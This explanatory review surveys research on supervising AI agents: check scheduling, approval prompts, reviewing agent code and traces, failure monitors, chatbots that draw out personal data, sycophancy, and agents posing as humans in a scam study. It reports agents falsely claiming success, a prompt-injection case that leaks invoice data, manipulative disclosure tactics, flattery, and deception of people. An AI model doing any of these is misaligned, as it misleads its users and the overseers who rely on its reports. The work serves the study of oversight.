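Turan treats a reviewer's attention as limited, which raises the question of where in a task to use it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat this question as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people use existing agents. When the final result was wrong, people usually went back through the steps to find the first mistake and told the agent how to fix it. The agent then redid everything from that point.

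From this pattern, Zhou and colleagues derived the expected time to finish a task if the user has verified everything up to step i and next checks after step j. In slightly condensed notation:

T(i, j) = c + P × V(j) + Σ Q(m) × [D(m) + R(m) + V(m − 1)]

c is the time one check takes, and P is the probability that all the steps since the last check are correct. V(j) is the shortest expected time to finish from step j onward. The sum runs over each step m from i + 1 to j. Q(m) is the probability that the first error is in step m, D(m) is the time the user needs to find and explain the error, and R(m) is the time the agent needs to redo steps m to j. A program works backwards from the end of the task, choosing the j that makes T smallest at each point.

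In one of their simulations, Zhou and colleagues assume that an agent gets each step right 91 percent of the time, a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting one past step takes 3 seconds, and redoing a step takes 10. The time to type a correction doesn't affect the best schedule, so these figures exclude it. With only one step left, the expected time is V = 10 + 0.09 × (3 + 10 + V), which gives 12.3 seconds. For a six-step task, checking after every step takes about 74 seconds on average, checking only at the end takes about 42, and the best schedule, with checks after the third and sixth steps, takes 40.4.

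The second check saves little in a task this short, but discovering an error late wastes more work as tasks get longer. The number of checks needed also depends on the agent's reliability. In a simulated 16-step task, the formula placed checks at nearly every step when the agent was right 70 percent of the time or less, and a single check at the end when it was right 99 percent of the time.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedules on 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The schedule cut the average time per task by 13.54 percent compared with checking only at the end, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 81 percent of participants preferred the schedule. Tasks took about 29 percent less time when the error came early and 4.5 percent more when it came late. Six of each person's seven trials contained an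 error, so the benefit should be smaller with an agent that makes fewer mistakes.

The formula includes time but not harm. It assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step, which isn't possible with a sent email. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions. The formula also assumes that a user who checks will find the error, but participants in the researchers' preliminary study missed an error in 5 of 40 trials.

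A rough rule for irreversible actions accounts for both points. A prompt is worth showing if q × d × H is greater than c, where q is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the user's detection rate, H is the harm expressed in seconds of the user's time, and c is the number of seconds the prompt takes. If one action in 100 is harmful and a prompt takes 10 seconds, a user who detects 59.6 percent of harmful actions should see prompts only for harm equivalent to losing at least 28 minutes. At the coding testers' detection rate of 13.6 percent, the threshold rises to about two hours. When users are less attentive, fewer actions are worth asking them about, and more of the risk has to be handled by other means.

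### Approval by consequence

A well-timed prompt can still describe the action inaccurately. In the preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, the most frequent error was a mismatch between what the agent reported doing and what it did. In one case, its list of activities showed a click on 4 July, while the screen showed 9 July. A prompt that repeats the agent's description would hide a mistake like this.

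Even an accurate description of a single action may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. Because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, the request doesn't show that the file contains data the user wanted to withhold.

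Hossain and colleagues propose a prompt that starts with the user's original restriction, word for word. It then shows the exact action and ties the approval to that action, as some payment systems tie approval to an amount and a payee. A single statement describes the combined effect of this action and the earlier ones, for instance that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The user can open the records behind each claim. The records come from software that logs the agent's actions and tracks which data it used to make each file, without relying on the agent's own account.

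Eighty unpaid volunteers each got one of four kinds of prompt, with 20 people per kind. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were malicious.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
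| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts by consequence was associated with a further drop in unsafe approvals, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 points is uncertain (95 percent interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more). The reorganisation made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either version. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

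The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short description. At 100 prompts a day, users would spend about 55 minutes reading instead of 27, which few people would tolerate. These prompts make more sense for the small number of consequential actions left after software has handled the rest. Hossain and colleagues also tested letting the tracking software block actions on its own. Across 120 malicious runs with one agent, unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 104 to 100. But when the logs were incomplete and the software blocked whatever it couldn't assess, the agent completed only 76.7 percent of legitimate tasks.

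Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those uncertain cases to a person, with a note on what evidence is missing. The person would depend on the software's summary, and a confident but wrong summary could produce the automation bias that the design is meant to prevent. All the summaries in their experiment were correct, so whether people would notice a wrong one is still untested.

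## Checking an agent's work after the fact

An approval prompt describes one action for the user to approve or reject. When an agent finishes a task, the user has to decide whether to accept a whole piece of work. Nothing marks where a fault might be, so the user has to think of what could have gone wrong and then find evidence of it. That evidence may not be in either the result or the agent's report.

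An agent's own report is a poor guide to whether it completed its task. *CURA* (2026) examined an agent that operates a computer through its screen, using OSWorld, a standard set of such tasks. Of 71 failed runs, 64 ended with a claim of success and none with an admission of failure. In 61 of the 64 false claims, the agent mentioned no obstacle. The paper found no evidence of strategic deception, so the agent more likely didn't recognise its own failures.

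Users may find more severe failures harder to notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way the user hadn't expected, for example by falsely reporting that it had done something. They then asked 73 experienced users about such failures. These users thought the failures they rated as more severe were also harder to notice. The ratings are impressions, and some users who said they had never encountered a type of failure may have missed it.

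### Six programming tasks with hidden defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people find faults in finished work. Their 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each used a coding agent to write six short functions for jobs such as merging class schedules and adding up members' charges. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a blatant defect, which made the supplied tests fail and came with a comment pointing to the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect: the code broke a requirement but still passed the tests.

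The instructions warned that the supplied tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They moved on when the tests passed and they were satisfied.

The researchers distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how confident people feel and how thorough they think they have been. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check the work, such as rereading the requirements or running extra tests. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 percent.

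| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes into one | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Drops members from all but one of their classes | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first status reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Waitlist | Keeps the first request listed instead of the earliest made | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
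| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

Detection rates ranged from 1 in 12 participants to 9 in 12 depending on the task, while confidence hardly changed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants failed to resolve the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. With only 12 people per task, the individual rates are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

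Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, at least relative to their own usual level. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it. They spent 62 percent of that time without typing, compared with 43 percent when they missed the defect. Measuring attention by clicks and keystrokes could therefore misclassify the most careful users as idle.

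Beginners resolved 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to these rates.

### Where the checks went wrong

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more to check the agent's work than run the supplied tests. But in 29 of the 43 cases that ended in failure, they never examined a risk specific to the task. Instead, they relied on the tests, reran an example or asked the agent to check its own code. In five more cases, they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but misread it, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

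Once participants had evidence that could reveal the defect, they resolved it in 26 of 35 cases. Thinking of the right test was harder. In the Conflicts task, they could have exposed the defect by entering one class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 in the same room, because the faulty code merges the two when it should keep them separate. This test takes about a minute, but only one person in twelve resolved the defect.

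Between the third and fourth tasks, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they resolved then rose from 28 to 51 percent. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but their checks were more often relevant to the task and they interpreted the results better. One participant concluded that the questions might contain a trap. Mean confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

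Seeing an agent fail may also make people more attentive for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive because only six people contributed to the 1-in-11 figure. Reading about failures may also have some effect. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that reading "horror stories" about agents had made them more cautious.

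Everyday detection could be lower than 39 percent, because four of the six pieces of work in the experiment were faulty and people find rare faults harder to spot than common ones. It could also be higher, because some participants said they put in little effort on tasks that felt unimportant. The average also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

### Reading an agent's trace

Many agents display a trace, a record of their steps and stated reasons, so that users can see how the agent reached a result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, reports three studies of what people can verify from a trace. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that works in a web browser. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology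 firm.

In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. One participant read in the trace that the agent had put three items in the shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held two. In six aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated one, and only three of the six participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

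Participants found the traces long and repetitive. The traces also listed only what the agent did, while some of the errors came from steps it had left out. In most of the faulty recipe lists, the agent hadn't scrolled down to the appetiser section.

The second study tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written account with links to screenshots, and a specification, which combined a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the assumptions the agent had made. For each display, participants judged three finished answers, two wrong and one right.

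| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Mean time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Account with links | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Each display had its own questions, so some of the differences may reflect how hard the questions were. The participants' reasons are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process looked reasonable or logical, and some pointed to the supporting evidence on the screen. A sensible plan can still contain a mistake at any step, and a flowchart shows the plan but hides much of the detail.

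For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked the checklist and assumptions to the relevant passages and screenshots in the full trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
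| Mean time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Mean confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published imply that people recognised no more wrong answers with the new interface than with the ordinary trace. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected when using the ordinary trace. People seemed to find errors faster with the new interface, but with so few participants, the 95 percent interval for the time saved includes zero. The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero.

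The checklist may have caused some of that confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand and deliberately based it on the agent's account, so any requirement the agent wrongly reported as complete got a green check mark. Hossain and colleagues left open whether people would notice a mistake in an otherwise well-organised summary. In this study, participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers and were more confident about those than about the 13 they caught.

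Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves. That may have hidden a difference between the interfaces, since someone who repeats the work doesn't rely on either one. Several participants said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

### When explanations reduce over-reliance

These results fit a pattern in older research on AI advice, where people often accepted wrong answers whether or not the AI explained them. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) disputed the conclusion that explanations don't help. They argued that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against what they stand to gain from it. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Over-reliance changed with the difficulty of the maze and the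 explanation and with the money at stake, and explanations reduced it in some conditions.

Mazes suit this argument because anyone can check a proposed route by following it to see whether it runs into a wall. An agent's claim that it has searched a whole website can't be checked so easily, and the only way to confirm it may be to search the site again.

The Billing task can illustrate, with invented figures, why a quick check may be worth doing when a slow one is not. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the agent's code mishandles refunds, and that a fault discovered later would take up an hour of the user's time. A check that would find the fault now is worth up to 0.10 × 60 = 6 minutes. The user could enter a $50 charge and a $50 refund for the same member and see whether the total is zero. That takes about a minute, so it is worth doing. Reading all the code might take 15 minutes,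 so a user who knew only of that option would have reason to skip it and accept the work.

An agent's explanation can change either side of this calculation. If the agent points to the line that handles refunds, the user may need only 3 minutes instead of 15, and the check becomes worthwhile. If the agent only asserts that the code handles refunds correctly, the check still takes 15 minutes, but the user may lower their estimate of the chance of a fault to 1 percent. Checking then seems worth only 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 minutes, so even the one-minute test seems not worth running.

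The apparently conflicting findings are compatible. An explanation reduces over-reliance when it lets people check the answer against something other than the agent's word, and when they think the check is worth the effort. Otherwise, an explanation is likely only to make people more confident in the answer.

The cost-benefit account leaves out people who don't realise they should be weighing whether to check. Some of the 12 AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said they skipped checks deliberately, but others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. In the experiment, most people who missed a defect believed they had met the requirements, so they would have seen little point in another test, even an easy one.

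An explanation could therefore help more by suggesting what to test. Dissanayake and colleagues propose that an agent's interface show what the passed tests establish and which requirements remain untested. For the Conflicts task, it could note that no test has covered classes that meet at the same minute. Participants in the Microsoft studies valued the lists of assumptions, and some used them to find errors. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find.

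### Supervising before and during the task

Some checks take a lot of work however well the agent explains itself. A user can open each recipe to see whether it contains tuna, but has to search again to find out whether the agent missed any. In such cases it may be better to supervise the agent earlier. *Human Oversight of Agentic Systems in Practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) identifies four forms of oversight among developers who use agents: they set limits before delegating a task, plan it jointly with the agent, monitor the agent as it works, and review the result.

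Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 participants supervise agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work and how closely they involved the user. The choice of strategy affected how often users faced problematic actions more reliably than it affected whether they corrected them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but users didn't become correspondingly better at stopping those that remained. No strategy was best on every subjective measure.

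In the formula for harmful actions let through, planning seems to reduce the number of harmful actions more than it raises the detection rate. It is therefore a useful complement to review, especially as Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions. But users who have approved a sensible plan may also trust the outcome more readily, as the participants who cited a reasonable process did. Chen and colleagues found that intervention depended partly on whether people could recognise that a risky moment called for their judgement.

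Software could help point out such moments. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for monitors that look for consequential choices the agent didn't bring to the user's attention, such as making an assumption about an unclear requirement or departing from instructions. The monitor must also locate the evidence, so the user can verify the finding without reading the whole trace.

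*CURA* describes a monitor that watches an agent's behaviour from outside and raises an alarm when a run seems likely to fail. In one test, the alarms brought in a more capable AI model on 38 runs, which rescued 23 of 70 failures. At least 32 of the failures therefore never reached that model, and a user who took the absence of an alarm as a sign of success would have accepted them.

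## Chatbots that collect personal information

People can also trust an agent too much by telling it things it doesn't need to know. An agent that books travel or fills in forms has to ask for some personal details, so a question about someone's age or family rarely seems unusual. The user answers while getting help, without an approval prompt to show that sharing the information is a decision, and can't take the answer back later. Much of the risk comes from the chatbot's operator, who writes its instructions and receives whatever it collects.

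### A trial of twelve chatbots

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested how much a chatbot's instructions affect the personal information users reveal. They built twelve chatbots by combining four sets of instructions with three freely downloadable models (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3). They randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of the twelve about anything they liked. Participants knew only that the study concerned their experience with a chatbot. Afterwards the researchers explained its real purpose and let them withdraw their data.

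The benign chatbot had no instructions to collect personal information. The direct chatbot openly asked for it throughout the conversation. A third chatbot gave a useful answer before asking, on the theory that people trade privacy for benefits. The reciprocal chatbot also answered before asking, but it expressed empathy, validated the user's feelings, told short stories about other people's similar experiences and promised confidentiality.

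The researchers used NuExtract, a language model that extracts information from text, to count the disclosures across 103 categories of personal data. One researcher also coded 60 conversations by hand, and agreement with the model was high (0.82, where 1 is perfect), which is good enough for comparing groups.

| Design | Personal information collected | Perceived privacy risk | Conversations with signs of discomfort | Confirmed false details (people) |
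|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Least, usually close to none | Low | Not given | 3 |
| Direct | Most | High | 33.6% | 16 |
| Useful answer first | Most | High | 19% | 17 |
| Reciprocal | More than benign, less than the other two | Lowest of the three collecting designs | None | 4 |

All three chatbot designs meant to collect personal information obtained significantly more of it than the benign design. The direct and useful-first designs collected the most, with no significant difference between them. Their results may have been similar because the direct chatbots also answered the user's request before asking for information in 54.1 percent of conversations, although nobody had told them to.

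The reciprocal chatbot collected less personal data than the direct and useful-first chatbots, even though it asked for it about as often. But participants trusted it as much as the benign chatbot, found its questions just as relevant and justified, and were no more likely to report giving it false information. The direct and useful-first chatbots received more false and incomplete answers. The paper's abstract calls the reciprocal strategy the most effective, which is true only if effectiveness includes going unnoticed.

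Participants' reports of lying seem reliable. Zhan and colleagues compared what people told the chatbot with the details they had given the recruitment service, and 57 of the 61 people they could check had described their honesty correctly. They could compare only basic facts, such as age and country of residence, so the trial doesn't show which design collected the most true information.

Discomfort seems to have protected people who used the direct chatbot. One participant wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated", and others gave it an invented name or only a vague region. The reciprocal chatbot did not cause this discomfort, so its users had less reason to withhold information.

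It isn't clear that empathy explains the reciprocal chatbot's success, because its questions also stayed closer to the subject. When a participant wanted advice about changing jobs, the useful-first chatbot asked for their name and age, and they had to repeat their question. Asking about their skills would have fitted the conversation and still revealed something personal. A few people found the reciprocal chatbot's stories about others inauthentic, though none complained about its supportive manner.

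Participants most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health or income. This roughly matches what people say about their own habits. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey by Zufferey and colleagues in which 277 chatbot users said they often shared details of their job or education, but rarely passwords, religion or political views.

The models in the trial date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current assistants. The larger Llama model collected more personal information than the two smaller models, and Mistral often stopped asking after the first few exchanges. A more capable model might therefore collect more, unless its developer has trained it to refuse such instructions. GPT-4o, a leading commercial model at the time, responded similarly to the same instructions in a test with invented user messages. The trial covered only one conversation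 per person, on a university's website, which participants may have trusted more than an unknown app.

### The same questions on a form

For comparison, Zhan and colleagues showed 50 other people an optional form before a promised chat. People could give details such as age, city, income and religion in return for a more personalised experience, or choose an equally prominent option to continue without giving any. Only 12 people (24 percent) disclosed anything. Four of them gave false information, including all three who filled in every field. The other eight gave only accurate details.

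The researchers compared these results with those of the two chatbots that had collected the most personal information, both using the larger Llama model. With the useful-first version, 39 of 40 people disclosed something, and with the reciprocal version, 40 of 43 did. They answered 84 and 88 percent of the personal questions, respectively. The paper compares these percentages with the 6 percent of people who completed the whole form, but the measures differ, because someone can answer most questions without answering all of them.

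The gap between 24 percent and more than 90 percent also depends partly on what counts as disclosure. A person who mentions a hobby while chatting has disclosed something, but the form had no field for hobbies apart from an open question at the end. The researchers recruited the form group separately, so the comparison isn't randomised. Even so, the difference is large, and the form made refusal much easier. It listed all its questions at once and had a button for declining, whereas a person in a conversation has to refuse each question individually, often just after receiving help.

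### Assistants that remember

Many assistants keep a memory of earlier conversations, which can lead users to disclose more personal information even when nobody designed the assistants to collect it. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated this with four recent models, including two versions of GPT-5.6. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, played 300 users with personal attributes taken from US census records, such as age, income and disability. Each simulated user had 80 conversations with an assistant, either with or without access to its notes from earlier ones.

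The researchers stored notes for assistants with and without memory, and had a model infer the user's attributes from them. By the later sessions, the notes from assistants with memory led to more correct inferences for every model, and the gap generally grew. In early sessions, memory sometimes led to fewer correct inferences, because users had less to explain and conversations were shorter.

The increase in disclosure comes from a loop in which the assistant uses what it has recorded and the user responds by revealing more. For example, a user mentions changing shifts at work, and the assistant records it. In a later session, the assistant's advice assumes the user works shifts. The user confirms this in passing and adds a detail, which the assistant also records. Users stated an exact attribute in about the same share of opening messages with memory (21.2 percent) as without it (20.5 percent).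 In messages after the assistant's first reply, the share was 18.5 percent with memory and 12.1 percent without.

Users can't easily escape this loop. If they correct a wrong assumption, they reveal the right answer, and if they say nothing, the wrong one stays in the notes. Refusing to discuss a subject can also give information away. In runs where simulated users avoided stating their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss it 14 percentage points more often than those with it, and a refusal shifted the model's next guess toward the more sensitive answer.

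Real people may disclose less than simulated users, which don't feel embarrassed or suspicious. In a pilot with eight people, the model inferred more new attributes about every participant when memory was on, even though the participants had instructions not to state any. This result supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size.

Real assistants store sensitive details. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96 percent of the entries without being asked, and 35 percent of the users had health information in memory.

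### Warmth, flattery and accuracy

The reciprocal chatbot combined a warm tone with approval of what the user felt, and researchers have tested the two separately. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied approval in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, where sycophancy means an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too much. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. When members of a Reddit forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

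Three experiments with 2,405 people then measured the effects. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their conduct. Those who used the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and were 13 percent more likely to want to use it again. Across this experiment and one with hypothetical conflicts, people trusted the endorsing chatbot 6 to 9 percent more.

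A friendly, human-like tone did not significantly change how participants judged their own conduct. Neither did telling them that a human rather than an AI had written the reply, although they trusted the supposed human more. Participants responded to being told that they were right, regardless of the chatbot's tone. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference in trust may come from people disliking criticism. They also measured what people said about trust rather than whether they would approve a payment or reveal an address.

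Other studies found mixed effects of warmth on trust. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that making a chatbot more human-like didn't raise trust overall, though an exploratory analysis found a rise among Brazilians. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that a warm style didn't change how often people checked a chatbot's answers or how accurate they were overall. But people agreed with the warm chatbot more often when it was wrong, and only seven participants mentioned its warmth when asked for comments.

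The evidence points more consistently to an effect on disclosure. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reviews the literature and concludes that human-like cues and empathetic replies can increase disclosure, even among people who otherwise guard their privacy. Someone may confide in a sympathetic listener without believing that the listener is especially competent, so disclosure can increase without a matching increase in trust ratings.

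Warmth may also make the models less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had a model rewrite the replies in a warmer style while keeping their content. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models made errors on 4 to 35 percent of questions, depending on the task. Warm training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average.

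The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. The warm models still did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of ability, which suggests that they still had the knowledge but had become less likely to contradict users.

Training in any style might have raised the error rates, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes their conclusion. Using controls trained on the same data, it attributes much of the accuracy loss to a mismatch between the training conversations and the models' earlier training data,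 and a smaller part to the warm rewriting.

The two findings may be compatible. A cold rewrite also changes the replies, so it could have cancelled some of the damage from the old conversations. In that case, comparing warm models with cold ones would exaggerate the effect of warmth. But *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* also found that rewarding models for empathy weakened their factual recall and honesty, so the trade-off remains.

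Together, the studies suggest how a friendly assistant could become both less reliable and more trusted. Training for warmth can make a model agree with its users' mistakes, and people trust a model more when it agrees with them. No experiment has yet tested both steps with the same model and the same people.

### Consent in the middle of a conversation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for processing personal data, and the person's consent is one of six. Article 4(11) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication that the person agrees to the processing, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, the company must be able to prove that the person consented. If a written document also covers other matters, the request for consent must be clearly separate from them and in plain language. Withdrawing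 consent must be as easy as giving it. If a company makes a service depend on consent to processing that the service doesn't need, that counts against the consent being freely given.

These rules suit forms well. The person sees which details the company wants and why, and can decline before handing anything over. The optional form in the trial worked much like this, and 76 percent of people declined. In a conversation, the notice usually comes at sign-up, before anyone knows what the user will talk about. Each later answer is voluntary in the everyday sense, but someone who tells a chatbot their age to get better advice hasn't thereby agreed that its operator may store it and use it for something else.

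When a chatbot asks for personal information skilfully, users find it harder to separate those requests from the rest of the conversation. Participants found the reciprocal chatbot's questions as relevant and justified as the benign chatbot's, so they probably experienced them as part of the help. Making a chatbot more natural to talk to also makes its requests for data harder to notice.

Informed consent is also difficult when details that seem harmless separately can identify someone together. In a hypothetical town of 60,000 people, a woman tells a chatbot four things about herself. Her sex leaves about 30,000 candidates. If one in 75 of them is her age, 400 remain, and if one in 50 of those is a nurse, 8 remain. If one in 8 of those has twins, the chatbot's operator has probably identified her, although she never gave her name and might have considered each answer too ordinary to refuse.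 These figures are invented and treat the four facts as unrelated, but Zhan and colleagues faced the same problem with their own data. Participants had agreed that the researchers could share anonymised conversations, but the researchers decided not to publish them because combinations of details might still identify people.

Withdrawing consent is also harder once an assistant has a memory. In the simulation by Kaneko and colleagues, the assistant added a new summary after every session and repeated earlier facts in later ones. Deleting the first mention of an illness wouldn't remove later summaries based on it. Article 9 also protects health information more strictly, requiring explicit consent or another specific exception. An entry that the system created without being asked is weak evidence of explicit consent. Users in the trial also sometimes described friends and relatives, who had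 no opportunity to consent.

Companies can rely on legal bases other than consent, such as the need to perform a contract. A booking agent, for example, needs a passenger's name. But a company can't use that basis to justify collecting more than the chatbot's task requires, and the GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits collection to what is necessary for its purpose. In practice, this principle has an advantage over consent because it doesn't depend on the user paying attention.

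### What could protect users

Asking for consent before every disclosure would fit the law's wording better, but it would cause the same approval fatigue as coding agents. Zhan and colleagues suggest notices that tell people what a chatbot is collecting as they talk, and software that stops messages containing personal details before they're sent. Such software has to judge whether a disclosure fits the context, and they point out that a reciprocal chatbot makes disclosure look appropriate. They also want users to learn how these strategies work, but don't think users should be mostly responsible for protecting themselves, because people can't weigh every consequence of every answer.

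A company could instead ask for consent to keep the data once, at the end of the chat, when the user knows what they have said. Similarly, participants in the trial learned its purpose after the chat and could then withdraw their data. An assistant could also list the facts it proposes to remember and store only those the user keeps. This would limit what an honest operator stores, but a dishonest one would already have the conversation.

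Kaneko and colleagues instructed ordinary assistants with memory not to state or presuppose the user's personal attributes in their replies. The notes then revealed about as much as without memory, while users kept most of the improvement in answer quality. Filtering what users said, or anonymising the stored notes, removed much more of that improvement.

An operator who wants the data won't add such an instruction, so Zhan and colleagues call for companies that host other people's chatbots to audit them. OpenAI's store alone had more than three million chatbots when they wrote, too many to review by hand. Automated tests could hold sample conversations with each chatbot and compare the personal details it requests with what its stated purpose requires. These tests might catch chatbots that users don't suspect, because the reciprocal design asked for personal data about as often as the direct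 one.

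## Agents that pose as people

The people who confided in Zhan and colleagues' chatbots knew they were talking to software. An agent that passes as a person removes that reason for caution. It might pose as a person on a scammer's instructions, as part of a company's product, or because deceiving someone would help it finish a task. There is a documented example of each, though the scam example comes from an experiment in which researchers acted as the scammers.

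### A week of messages with a person and a machine

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends or courts the victim by text for weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff only found victims and won their trust. Senior staff then took over and extracted the money.

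From late 2024 onward, the researchers interviewed 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, for instance to translate messages or draft replies. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes similar activity by a group of accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that the company banned. None of the insiders knew of an AI agent that handled the whole trust-building stage alone. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper.

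To test whether an agent could pose as a person and follow a scammer's plan, Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks for a study of how people form relationships online. Of the 32 who enrolled, 22 finished. For seven days, they exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They believed both partners were human, but one was an agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' manuals, without the romance. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

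The agent got 46 percent of participants to install its app, compared with 18 percent for the human partners. Participants also trusted the agent more, rating it 3.78 on a five-point scale and the human partners 3.31 (Greenberg, 2026, *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, Wired).

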